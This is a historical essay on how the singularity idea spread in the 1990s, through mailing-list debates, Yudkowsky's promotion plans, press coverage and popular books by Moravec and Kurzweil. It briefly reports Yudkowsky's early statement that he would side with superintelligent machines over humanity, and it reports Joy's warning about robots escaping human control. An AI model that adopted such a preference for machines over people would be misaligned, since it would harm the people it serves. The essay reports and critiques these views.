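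The novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of hopes for human transcendence. For most of history people had sought a higher state through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. More recently some had looked for it in knowledge and technique, and Brin listed Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power in the 1950s, space colonies in the 1970s and the encryption of all messages in the 1990s. These hopes often came with contempt for present society, which he said is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds". The comparison is a reason to check the evidence for a singularity more carefully, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is the kind of hopeful reasoning he had just warned against.

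People disagreed just as sharply about speed. Max More, a co-founder of *Extropy* and the Extropians' best-known leader, expected human-level AI but doubted that much greater minds would quickly follow. He pointed out that Earth already had plenty of human-level minds, and that the ones studying cognition had not made themselves any smarter. He argued that a superintelligence would also need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". The programmer Alexander Chislenko distrusted trend lines altogether. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

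Yudkowsky was almost alone at the other extreme. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction. He reasoned that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to do it. Bostrom objected to this reasoning with his park bench example, in which a very intelligent machine could care only about benches.

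In his reply, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson on comprehension. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he called a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "less knowable" than before, "still very credible". He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and took that as a reason to be careful, because many successful ideologies had presented their goal as both good and inevitable. He also noticed that hardly any of the thirteen had raised the objection he heard most elsewhere, that nobody could build a machine equal to a person. He raised it himself by imagining a world in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, so that a millionfold gain in computing power brings only twice the benefit of a thousandfold gain.

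The open debate did not go as Hanson had hoped. Near the end of the first week he said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy and that his supporters could answer for him. On 16 September Vinge restated his position as two modest claims about superhuman intelligence and its effects. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden transition, and the next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

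Two days later Yudkowsky described the debate in a parody of the King James Bible. In it, Vinge, a mathematician, sees the singularity as a place where models break down, Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson, an economist, sees growth at "a rapid but knowable pace". Everyone has an amateur's grasp of the other fields and trusts his own. The parody fits the thirteen comments well. People's training seems to have influenced what they found plausible at least as much as Vinge's writing did.

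*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints part of the discussion in a book of transhumanist writings. It includes eight of the thirteen commenters and leaves out Yudkowsky, so the group in the book is more sceptical than the one on the web page.

### From debate to promotion

Yudkowsky had been thinking about publicity since at least November 1996, when he proposed a form letter to introduce outsiders to the singularity. He thought the "Singularity meme" would spread faster than Extropian culture as a whole because it was smaller and easier to remember. His proposed title for the letter was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He said the end of history would get attention, the date would add urgency, and the last phrase would keep readers from confusing the letter with environmental warnings or religious prophecy.

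Finney agreed that the letter gave a plausible "big picture" but thought it was too confident. He wrote that the date might have dramatic impact, but that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s with almost nothing to show for it. He was also unsure about the plan to offer the singularity as an interim meaning of life, because if nobody could understand life afterwards, nobody could promise that it would be more meaningful. This exchange is some of the clearest evidence that a promoter of the idea chose its presentation for effect. It does not show whether the presentation worked or whether the promoter sent the letter to anyone.

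In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate list for "Singularitarians". His announcement (Yudkowsky 1999, in *LIST*) repeated three complaints about the Extropians' list: it had too little about what to do now, nobody on it had the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor. The new list barred debate about whether the singularity was desirable. Members needed his approval, and because they had more intelligence than money, he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" with a mild interest. He also promised to post data on how the average internet user reacted to the singularity. The data would be direct evidence of how people received the idea, but posts were semi-confidential unless the poster marked them public, and no copy of the data has turned up.

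Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from someone who believes a singularity will happen to someone who works to bring one about. He insisted on separating the singularity from religion, arguing that "if you do something by pressing a button, it's technology", while doing it with a spell is magic. Singularitarians could privately believe that the singularity was the Apocalypse of their faith, but he asked them to mention this once at most. He expected "a lot of loonies" if the movement went public and wanted to protect the word's reputation.

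*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed giving the full idea to internet tycoons and programmers, and a version of it to science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*. Yudkowsky thought the safest course required politicians not to interfere and television not to make a fad of the subject. He doubted that this would last, because if his group did not spread such a powerful idea, someone else would. He was willing to tone it down in introductory pages and print, but not on the more advanced websites, since opponents would accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity either way.

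The plan was to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would exist before nanotechnology could be used in a devastating war. A nonprofit organisation would raise money and pay researchers. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in July 2000, less than four years after the four-line argument on the list. The singularity then had an organisation that people could join or give money to, as nanotechnology had had since 1986.

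Yudkowsky also let others copy his texts. *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which began as a response to Hanson's discussion, could be posted on any website as long as the copy was complete and linked to the original. Vinge had given similar permission in a notice attached to his essay.

### How the meaning drifted

In December 1999 Michael Swaine, a columnist for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, described the singularity as the rapid pace of change and the failure of prediction that came with it. Yudkowsky objected in a letter that the magazine printed in March 2000. The letter is easy to find today because Yudkowsky posted it to the list again in July 2001, when someone asked what the singularity was.

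He described the change in meaning as a circle. The word went from infinities in mathematics to black holes in physics, and Vinge borrowed it from physics to name the limit on how far a writer can extrapolate. Other people then tried to calculate the date, usually by extending Moore's law to the power of a human brain. They drew similar graphs for the year when engineers would work with single atoms, or when life expectancy would rise by more than a year each year. Some enthusiasts speculated that self-improving minds would make progress infinite, and Yudkowsky admitted to having done so "half-seriously". Eventually people confused the graphs with the infinities, and any curve that shot upwards could count as a singularity. His example was world population, which fits a curve reaching infinity in 2029 and has nothing to do with superhuman minds.

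Yudkowsky's history is plausible, and the messages of 1996 support his account of his own part in it, but it starts too late. He credited Vinge with first using the word about the future, although Ulam had used it in 1958 for where accelerating technology seemed to lead. The looser meaning that annoyed Yudkowsky in 2000 was in some ways the older one. People on the list also came to the idea through different works by Vinge. Finney, who had learned of it from *Marooned in Realtime*, pointed out in 1998 that advanced AI does not seem to cause the singularity in that novel, where technology links people into a group mind.

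The letter did not settle what "singularity" meant, even among Yudkowsky's allies. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, written after the *Principles*, defined it as "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast" and explained it with the old series of halving intervals, adding only that nanotechnology would help. Worley then called it a turning point in the history of the universe, and after that a horizon. The FAQ referred newcomers to Hanson's discussion for more detail, and that discussion included Vinge's statement that nothing in his version becomes infinite.

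## How the press and popular books presented the idea

In the 1990s, people were more likely to read about the idea in a newspaper, magazine or popular science book than on the Extropians' list or in Hanson's discussion, which most never saw. Journalists and publishers decided how to present it to these readers. Media scholars use the term "framing" for the choice of what a story is about, who speaks in it and which comparisons it draws. A writer could get every fact right and still present superhuman intelligence as a forecast, a strange group's creed, science fiction or a danger.

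### Ed Regis and ideas that were "almost crackpot"

Ed Regis taught philosophy at Howard University and wrote for *Omni*. His book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), subtitled *Science Slightly Over the Edge*, is about people with enormous plans. They include Drexler and Moravec, as well as cryonicists, who freeze the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and a builder of private rockets.

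Regis explained how he chose them in a 1990 interview with the magazine *Cryonics*. Keith Henson, one of the people in the book, later posted the interview to Usenet. In Henson (1992), *Cryonics background material available*, Regis says he wanted ideas "so far out that they're almost crackpot, but not quite". By a crackpot he meant someone whose proposal breaks a known law of science, such as the inventor of a perpetual motion machine. An idea can pass this test and still be extremely unlikely.

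The book's tone came from Regis's own change of mind. At a conference at Los Alamos he heard Dave Criswell propose taking the Sun apart, and he was furious that taxpayers were paying for such work. Then he read the paper and found it more and more plausible. He sold the story to *Omni*, which started his career as a popular writer. He still considered himself conventional. He did not want to become a computer program, and he did not expect any of the wonders in his book within fifty years.

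Publishers Weekly's review, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, called Regis's book "hilarious but nevertheless sympathetic". Rheingold's review, *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition*, described the book's subjects as "technology cults" and Regis as an anthropologist visiting them on an expedition. Reason's *Weird Science* granted that many of the subjects had solid credentials but compared them to medieval theologians discussing angels on the head of a pin. The reviewer complained that they talked at length about what tiny repair robots could do but hardly at all about where the robots would come from. Good's argument has a similar gap, since it begins only after somebody has built an ultraintelligent machine.

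The reviews of the book by Rheingold and in *Reason* covered frozen heads and rockets, but neither mentioned an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines.

Regis then profiled the Extropians for the October 1994 issue of *Wired*. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he had attended their first conference, where Moravec argued in his keynote that robots would inevitably supersede humans. *The Politics of Transhumanism* includes a passage from the profile about Max O'Connor's decision to become Max More as a constant reminder "to keep moving forward". IEET says the profile greatly increased the group's visibility, but gives no figures.

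### The same report in two newspapers

In spring 1995, the British newspaper *The Observer* ran a cover story on the Extropians, *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995). Six days later, the *Ottawa Citizen* ran a shorter version, *Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995). In June, *Wired* printed Kelly's interview with Vinge.

| | *The Observer*, 26 March | *Ottawa Citizen*, 1 April | *Wired*, June |
|---|---|---|---|
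| What is it about? | A group's hopes and habits | The same | One man's ideas and fiction |
| Who speaks? | More and four people around him | More and two other Extropians | Vinge and Kelly |
| Does it state the argument for superhuman intelligence? | No | No | Yes, briefly |
| Does it quote an outside critic? | No | No | No |
| What are the main comparisons? | A cult, science fiction, the American Dream | Science fiction, the American Dream | The rise of humans among the animals |

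McClellan opened with a man called Jay Prime Positive, who was planning which bodies to use after uploading his mind. The article also covered cryonics, private ownership of the air, a special handshake and one member's work as a lingerie model. It never used the word "singularity", although Vinge's essay had been circulating for two years. McClellan came closest to the idea when reporting that Extropians thought computers had started a new stage in human evolution, and that More expected people with implants and robot bodies to be "as gods". The article showed that some people hoped to become superhuman, but did not explain why anyone might expect superhuman minds to appear.

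McClellan raised most of the doubts himself. The group's plan for a cheerful cable news programme reminded him of Soviet reports on tractor production, and he admitted it was hard not to dismiss the Extropians as "techno-nuts". He then partly retracted this, writing that scientists in respectable American laboratories discussed the same ideas, but he did not name or quote any. Quoting one, whether for or against the ideas, would have helped readers judge them more than describing the handshake did.

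More answered the charge of eccentricity by complaining that people "don't distinguish different kinds of far-outedness". He said that Extropian ideas needed no new physics, and that the Extropians just followed a chain of thought further than most people would. The distinction is a good one, and close to the test Regis had used. A computer that outthinks people would not contradict a well-tested law, as a perpetual motion machine would. But a long chain of thought can fail at any step. If an argument has six independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is only about 26 per cent.

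Journalists sometimes lumped these ideas together. In June 1999 Alex Heard, an editor at *Wired*, asked on the Extropians' list for help with an issue about future technologies that people wanted but did not yet have. Heard's examples put life extension and better computers next to teleporting and head transplants. Heard wanted to combine "a sense of fun with serious reporting".

The *Citizen* used McClellan's reporting with a different headline and introduction. It dropped the word "cult," which had been only in the line under *The Observer*'s headline. Editors usually write such lines, so McClellan may not have chosen the word. The new introduction was hardly more respectful. It said that the Extropians "insist they're not cyberspace cadets" and added "Earth calling Max."

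The shorter article also left out some links with science fiction, including a member who made props for film and television. A more serious loss is in More's defence, where the *Citizen* text has his complaint about people who ignore different kinds of far-outedness but not his explanation that the ideas need no new physics. The quotation has no closing mark in the surviving transcript, so a copyist may have lost the rest. If the editors cut it, Canadian readers saw More demand a distinction without learning what it was. The article appeared on April Fools' Day, presumably by coincidence.

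### Vinge's narrow claim

Vinge distanced himself from such people. "All sorts of apocalyptic visions are floating around, but mine is very narrow," he told Kelly. *If* people ever made machines as smart as themselves, he said, it would be a small leap to suppose that even smarter machines would soon follow, and that would end the human era. Someone could accept this argument without supporting cryonics or the sale of air.

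*Wired*'s introduction to the interview left out the "if" and said Vinge believed machines "are about to rule the human race", which is more certain and more sinister than his answer. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes his conditional answer in full but lists it as a prediction, dated 1 January 1995.

The interview also left out Vinge's best evidence, the steady improvement of computer hardware, which he had relied on in the 1993 essay. When Kelly asked whether he saw any sign of an approaching singularity, Vinge instead cited Fermi's paradox and suggested that other civilisations might have become too strange for us to interact with. Our failure to detect other civilisations is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with there being none.

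He said that if he could visit the future and return, he would go fifty years ahead, because by then either the singularity would have happened or people would know in detail why it could not. That moved his deadline to 2045, fifteen years after the latest date in the essay.

Vinge shared some of the hopes he distanced himself from. He said his dream was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", but he doubted that he would survive the change. He compared a person to a thimbleful of dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool and finally the Atlantic, where nobody could find the colour any more. Kelly challenged him only on this point, saying that so much growth sounded more like birth than death. The exchange is a good discussion of personal identity, but Kelly did not question whether the machines would come.

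Some science-fiction readers already knew the idea well enough to laugh at it. In Spring 1994, *Science Fiction Eye*, which *Bruce Sterling's Catscan Columns* identifies as an amateur magazine of criticism, published a satire that treated the singularity as an illness. The satire also made the serious point that if superhuman minds will soon redo everybody's work, it is hard to see why anyone should spend ten years designing a chip. The passage from it in the historical dictionary of science fiction includes the line "You've all seen the effects" and does not explain the term. A year later, *The Observer* gave a general audience neither the word nor the argument.

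### Moravec's *Mind Children*

Popular science writers presented related claims as forecasts, with dates and calculations that reviewers could attack. Harvard University Press published Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988. One of the press's advisers was John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had named the field of artificial intelligence. His report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), recommended publication mainly because the book contained so many interesting ideas, though he found only some of them convincing and expected most readers to feel the same.

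Moravec expected robots to match people within forty years. The physicist Roger Penrose outlined the reasoning in *Matter Over Mind* (Penrose, 1990), a review for The New York Review of Books:

1. Computers can already do what the retina, an outpost of the brain, does.
2. The retina is a known fraction of the brain, so its computing power can be scaled up to give a figure for the whole.
3. That figure is about a thousand times the power of the best computers of the late 1980s, and a million times the power of those used in robotics.
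4. The past growth of computing power shows how long the improvement will take.

A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so the forecast required the computers in robots to double in power every two years. Penrose thought the case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for somebody who already believed that thinking is computation. But he gave the second step little weight because he thought scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do.

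Penrose was more annoyed that Moravec treated the belief itself as settled. He described two alternatives. Searle held that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious, and Penrose himself had argued, in a book published the year before, that conscious thought involves something no computer can imitate. His main complaint was that Moravec did not show "where the science ends and the science fiction begins". Moravec's book moves from robot vision to bringing the dead back to life by calculating the past in reverse. Penrose would not have objected to such ideas in a novel, but he called this one "a total misconception".

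Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, gave *New Yorker* readers a warmer account of Moravec's "tonic book". Moravec's frankness about how badly robots coped with ordinary rooms impressed him. A robot could learn to play expert chess more easily than it could learn to move the pieces. After such a sober beginning, Leithauser felt he had to treat "even the most outlandish" of the later predictions with respect. Readers rarely report, as he did, how the order of a book affected their trust in it. His reaction is also a reason for caution, since Moravec could understand the robots of 1988 very well and still be wrong about minds in 2028.

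Leithauser still found part of Moravec's argument misleading. Moravec first put "pain" and "pleasure" in quotation marks when he used them for a robot's warning and success signals, then dropped the marks and wrote as though the machine had feelings. Leithauser compared the book to *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* because both Jekyll and Moravec wanted to separate two halves of human nature. Leithauser suggested that people might make themselves extinct on the day they made themselves immortal.

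### Broderick and Kurzweil

Damien Broderick's *The Spike* (1997) used Vinge's term directly. The historical dictionary quotes the book's second page, where Broderick wrote that a technological singularity "is expected to erupt" around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030. He did not say in that sentence who expected it. No review of the first edition in a major newspaper or journal has turned up, so it is hard to say how critics received the book.

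Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) received far more attention, partly because two similar books, Moravec's *Robot* and *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, appeared within months of it. Kurzweil expected computers to pass the brain's computing power by about 2020. He thought silicon chips would reach their limits at around the same time, but that some other technology would take over without a pause. He also predicted that people would gradually replace their brains and bodies until they were software.

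Kurzweil's timeline runs to 2099, which makes the book an awkward introduction to the singularity. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* points out that the book contains no moment after which people can no longer understand events. Kurzweil described accelerating change and superhuman minds, but readers who learned about the singularity from him would have missed the limit on prediction, which is what Vinge had named the singularity.

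In *Hello, HAL*, a review in the *New York Times*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) judged it the best of the three books. He called all of them "creditable efforts at popularization", though he wondered whether the whole idea was a marketing ploy for an industry seeking investors. He enjoyed Moravec's predictions as "good knockabout stuff" but found the passages on consciousness incoherent. He also thought all three authors relied too much on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's, as Tech Monitor reported.

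*Nature* published a more positive review, *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, in which Casti (1999) recommended both Kurzweil and Moravec. He wrote of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely". This was strong support in a leading scientific journal, although it came in a book review and not a refereed paper. As an example, Casti wrote that the first million instructions per second had taken 90 years to achieve, while another million now took a day. This does not justify his claim, because steady doubling produces the same effect. Something that doubles every year adds one unit a day once it reaches about 530 units (530 × 0.693 ÷ 365 ≈ 1). The example shows that computing power had grown enormously, but not that the doubling was speeding up or would continue.

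Searle attacked Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. For the sake of argument, he accepted Kurzweil's forecasts of how computing power would grow and what computers would be able to do, but he denied that any of this would make them conscious. He wrote that a computer simulation of a brain cannot produce a mind, just as a simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza. He also applied a version of his "Chinese Room" argument to chess. A man who knows nothing about the game could win by looking up meaningless symbols in a rule book, so Searle argued that winning does not prove a computer understands chess.

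Moravec wrote to the editors of both papers. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, Moravec (1999) objected to McGinn calling the Chinese Room "devastating". He estimated that a man following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about a man in a room, but it does not refute Searle, who could reply that doing the same steps faster adds no understanding. Moravec's reply to Searle, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, again described a "chasm" between philosophers and scientists of the mind.

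This dispute matters less to the singularity than its prominence suggests, because a machine that designs better machines could transform the world whether or not it feels anything. Vinge had conceded in 1993 that the singularity might never come if Searle was right, but the reasoning in Searle's review did not require that concession. Penrose had already pointed out that if Searle was right and people handed over their authority to robots anyway, "insentient robots" would rule the planet. Readers of these reviews saw famous philosophers disagreeing with the forecasters and could easily have concluded that the objections weakened the forecast more than they did.

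### Comparisons with science fiction and religion

Reviewers of the 1999 books often referred to science fiction. The *New York Times* headline named HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the *Los Angeles Times*' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* also opened with HAL. McGinn began by asking whether aliens had already landed. Searle felt the need to tell readers that Kurzweil did not intend his book as science fiction or satire. Killheffer's *Books*, in *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, covered Kurzweil and Moravec together with a collection by Arthur C. Clarke.

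The comparison with fiction was not always an insult. Penrose thought that science fiction could help scientists by stimulating the imagination. Hutchinson (2000), in *Essay Review*, gave a better reason to keep fiction and forecasts apart. Readers of a novel agree to suspend disbelief, so its author can develop an idea "relatively unhindered by immediate factual criticism". Readers of a forecast have not agreed to this, so its author has to face that criticism.

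Some writers compared the forecasters with believers. A writer in Lingua Franca, an American magazine about academic life, suspected Moravec of being "an undiagnosed Orphic", a reference to an ancient Greek cult that wanted to free the soul from the body. Stalder (2000), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, thought Kurzweil's book might be a better guide to the "strange world view" of some computer scientists than to the future. Such comparisons may describe the forecasters accurately, but they focus on why people hold a belief and can leave the belief itself unexamined.

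In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) compared Extropianism with religion and Marxism, saying that all three offer simple certainties to people who find ordinary life confusing. He based much of this on one friend, Alexander Chislenko, who had died that year, and admitted that one man was not enough evidence for a psychology of the whole movement. He also explained what the singularity was and described Yudkowsky's plan for a self-improving AI. His essay shows that a critical article about the group could include the argument about the singularity, which McClellan had left out.

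### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, presented the subject as a danger in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. His essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), his main worry was that the products of these fields could copy themselves and spread. Nuclear weapons require huge facilities, but a small group might be able to misuse these technologies. Joy wanted people to consider giving some of them up.

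Joy warned about robots escaping human control, but much of his warning would apply even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind, because a harmful organism or a self-copying machine does not need to be intelligent. His essay is therefore evidence that *Wired* gave prominence to fears about new technology, but only partly evidence that the magazine spread the idea of the singularity.

Joy's reputation helped spread the story. A newspaper report called him "one of the nation's leading technical authorities". He had earned that reputation in software and computer design, which did not make him an expert on genetics or molecular machines. IATP, an American farm-policy institute, copied the report to its website. The institute was probably interested in genetically engineered crops, so at least some people came across the warning through a subject unrelated to AI.

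*The Register* called Joy's essay a landmark but expressed "considerable cynicism" about whether a robotic world was possible. It pointed to the relative failure of artificial intelligence and wondered whether some law of nature prevents a machine from being more intelligent than its inventor. Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion, which its programmers could not have done themselves, though one game does not settle the question for intelligence in general. *The Register* also complained that sensationalists had seized on Joy's quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

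More answered Joy, Sun's chief scientist, in May 2000 with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He wrote that scientists expect an author to know the earlier work on a subject, and he accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about it. Five years earlier, *The Observer* had introduced More with references to a cult and a handshake.

### The few recorded reactions

These articles and books cannot show how ordinary readers reacted to them. A reader might have laughed at Jay Prime Positive and then looked up the Extropians, or admired Kurzweil's graphs and soon forgotten them. A historian would need letters, diaries or surveys from the time to find out, and even those would over-represent people with strong opinions.

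The few surviving reactions to *Great Mambo Chicken* show that readers interpreted it differently. In April 1992 Stephen Morris recommended the book on Usenet as a "skeptical (and rather funny)" account of cryonics. Henson replied the next day that Regis had no doubt the cryonicists were serious, and posted two admiring reviews from the cryonicists' magazine. Both men were partly right, since Regis was funny about cryonics and did not want it for himself, but believed it might work.

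The Extropians did not always mind how journalists described them. Hanson put *The Observer*'s paragraph about his work on his website, under the misspelt title *The Tommorow People* (1995), even though it ends with a joke about Extropians who never look down. In December 1999 Robert Owen, a member of the list, read a *Wired* article that called them "techno-believers with boundless faith" in science. He disliked some of the journalese but found that description "unobjectionable". Both men already knew the ideas and could check the articles against them, while *Observer* readers new to the subject had only McClellan's account.

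## Where readers say they met the idea

Some readers recorded where they had come across the singularity, and most named one of Vinge's books of fiction. Nobody seems to have named the *Omni* column. Readers often mention the 1993 essay, but usually as the place to look up the idea.

### A library copy of Vinge's stories

The most exact account is *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message to the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky had grown up with Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken* and looked forward to uploading his mind and exploring the galaxy. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names ... and Other Dangers* from a library. He read in the second paragraph of page 47 that human history would reach "a kind of singularity". He thought "Yes, he's right," and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity".

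This is unusually good testimony, because Yudkowsky wrote it only about two years afterwards and gave a page number that readers can check. But he was telling a conversion story to people who shared his interests, and real first encounters are often less tidy. In a 2008 essay, *Raised in Technophilia* (Read the Sequences), he named a different childhood influence, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine. He could easily have read both books as a child, but the book a person remembers depends partly on the point he is making, and in 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about faith in technology.

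Most of the sentence on page 47 came from Vinge's *Omni* column. Both versions start with the same twelve words and end with the world passing beyond our understanding. In the middle, Vinge replaced the comparison to a black hole with "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Yudkowsky was a small child when the column appeared and could hardly have read it then, but he found its main claim in a library book about thirteen years later.

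Yudkowsky does not seem to have known about the column even in 2000. In his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he credited Vinge with the first use of "singularity" in writing about the future and quoted page 47 as his evidence.

### Other first encounters

Finney told the list in 1998 that he had learned of the idea from *Marooned in Realtime*. More, the Extropians' best-known leader, gave dates for his own reading in a 2024 tribute to Vinge, also called *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He read *True Names* in 1987, *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989 and *A Fire Upon the Deep* in February 1993. He probably kept a record, since few people can remember the month in which they read a novel 35 years ago. All three dates are earlier than the symposium in Ohio, so More had read at least three of Vinge's books before he could have read the essay.

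In an interview with AFP (2025), Stross recalled the Extropians' mailing list as one of the inspirations for *Accelerando*, his 2005 novel about three generations of a family living through a singularity. In a 2023 comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More had made the stronger claim that Stross said he got all the novel's many ideas from years of reading the list. As a founder of the Extropian movement, More had some reason to give the list most of the credit. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* instead credits Vinge, whose concept it says shaped Stross's career more than any other influence. Both accounts may be right, since people on the list constantly discussed Vinge.

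Stross also told AFP that he believes Kurzweil "strip-mined" the list for his books. He offered no evidence in the interview, and Kurzweil's own remarks do not settle the matter. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online event for science-fiction readers, Kurzweil cited von Neumann as saying that technology would reach "a point of almost infinite power". Ulam's obituary of von Neumann does not mention such power, so Kurzweil was probably working from memory or from someone else's summary. *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term technological singularity* (2024) reproduces a news obituary that quotes a 2005 interview with Kurzweil. In that interview, he credited Vinge with "some really key insights" and called von Neumann's remark casual. He did not say on either occasion where he had first met the idea.

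### The essay as a reference

People explaining the singularity to others were more likely to name the essay. On the web page for his 1998 discussion, Hanson called it Vinge's "first article on the topic". He knew that Vinge had been speaking about the subject since the 1980s but overlooked the column. In the 2008 conversation, the interviewer introduced Vinge to listeners by citing his "seminal article with NASA".

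Brad Templeton may not have learned the idea from the text he cited. In 4brad's *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024* (2024), he wrote that Vinge introduced the name and the concepts in the essay. But Templeton also knew Vinge's fiction very well, having worked with him on an electronic edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep* shortly after the novel came out.

The introductions for newcomers were less consistent. The Extropians' FAQ relied on *Marooned in Realtime* to explain what Vinge meant by the singularity, and Worley's referred people to Hanson's discussion.

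| When | Who | What they named | Why they named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | A character of Stiegler's | Vinge, with no title | To explain the word |
| 1993 | Brand | *Marooned in Realtime* | It had made him want an article from Vinge |
| September 1998 | Yudkowsky | *True Names ... and Other Dangers* | First encounter, about two years earlier |
| September 1998 | Finney | *Marooned in Realtime* | First encounter, at most 12 years earlier |
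| 1998 | Hanson | The 1993 essay | As Vinge's first article on the topic |
| March 2000 | Yudkowsky | *True Names ... and Other Dangers* | As the first use of the word |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Vinge and von Neumann, with no titles | To give credit |
| 2024 | More | Three books by Vinge | Reading from 31 to 37 years earlier |
| 2024 | Templeton | The 1993 essay | As the origin of the name and concepts |
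| 2025 | Stross | The Extropians' list | As an inspiration for a novel published 20 years earlier |

Vinge named the column more reliably than anyone else. When someone in the 2002 chat asked about the first realistic discussion of the singularity in fiction, he replied that he had used the term at a meeting in 1982 and then in *Omni*. He did not mention any of his own stories.

### Tributes after Vinge's death

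People who had known or read Vinge published their memories within days of his death on 20 March 2024. The novelist Michael Swanwick wrote on Flogging Babel (2024) that Vinge took an obscure idea of von Neumann's and made it "a household word", and Templeton used the same phrase. They were describing 2024, after Kurzweil's books and a decade of news about AI. If the singularity ever became a household word, it did so well after the 1990s. Asked in 2008 whether society at large had taken up the idea, Vinge answered, "I don't think it has consciously impinged especially."

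The tributes disagree about dates. *In Memoriam*, from the science-fiction writers' association SFWA, says Vinge popularised the idea in 1983. The news obituary also gives 1983 and quotes the column, but a reader commenting in the same discussion wrote that the 1993 essay "coined the word". More's tribute quotes a 1997 interview in which Vinge said his estimates had not changed and that he would be surprised by a singularity "before 2004 or after 2030", although the 1993 essay gives the earlier date as 2005.

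More than two dozen readers left comments on File 770, a news site for science-fiction fans. They praised *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *The Peace War* and the later novel *Rainbows End*. None of them mentioned the column or the essay, partly because fans visit such a site to talk about novels. One reader wrote that *True Names ... and Other Dangers* had set the course of their life, but an archived copy of the page leaves out commenters' names, so this reader may already be in the table.

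Another reader remembered hearing Vinge talk about the singularity at the University of California, Santa Cruz, before *A Fire Upon the Deep* appeared. Vinge may have persuaded many people at such talks, few of whom would have had a text to cite. Other readers found him by chance. A commenter on the newsletter Noahpinion came across him while looking for books by Joan D. Vinge, a science-fiction writer who was once married to him.

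### What word counts can add

Counting words in old texts avoids relying on memory, but the main difficulty is choosing which words to count. A count of "singularity" alone would include many uses from physics and mathematics. Counting "technological singularity" would avoid most of those but miss most of the early uses of the idea. Of the five examples from before 2001 in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, only Broderick's, from 1997, contains the full phrase. Vinge wrote "a kind of singularity" in *Omni*, and the other three have "Singularity" with a capital letter. Nobody seems to have published a count of the full phrase in the books or newspapers of these years, and a low count would not prove that few people were discussing the idea.

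The dictionary's examples suggest that science fiction was the main channel, but its editors were looking for the vocabulary of science fiction. The *Omni* column is followed by a story in *Analog*, an amateur magazine of criticism, a novel and a popular science book by a novelist. One volunteer, Malcolm Farmer, submitted or suggested three of the five, so the selection depends heavily on what he happened to read. The 1993 essay is not among the examples. In the latest example, from *The New Yorker* in 2011, "the Singularity" is presented as Kurzweil's term, although a character of Stiegler's had attributed it to Vinge in 1989.

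The largest relevant count covers artificial intelligence in general. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Three paid workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism. They also marked which hopes and fears it expressed, from a list that included a singularity that benefits humanity and one that harms it.

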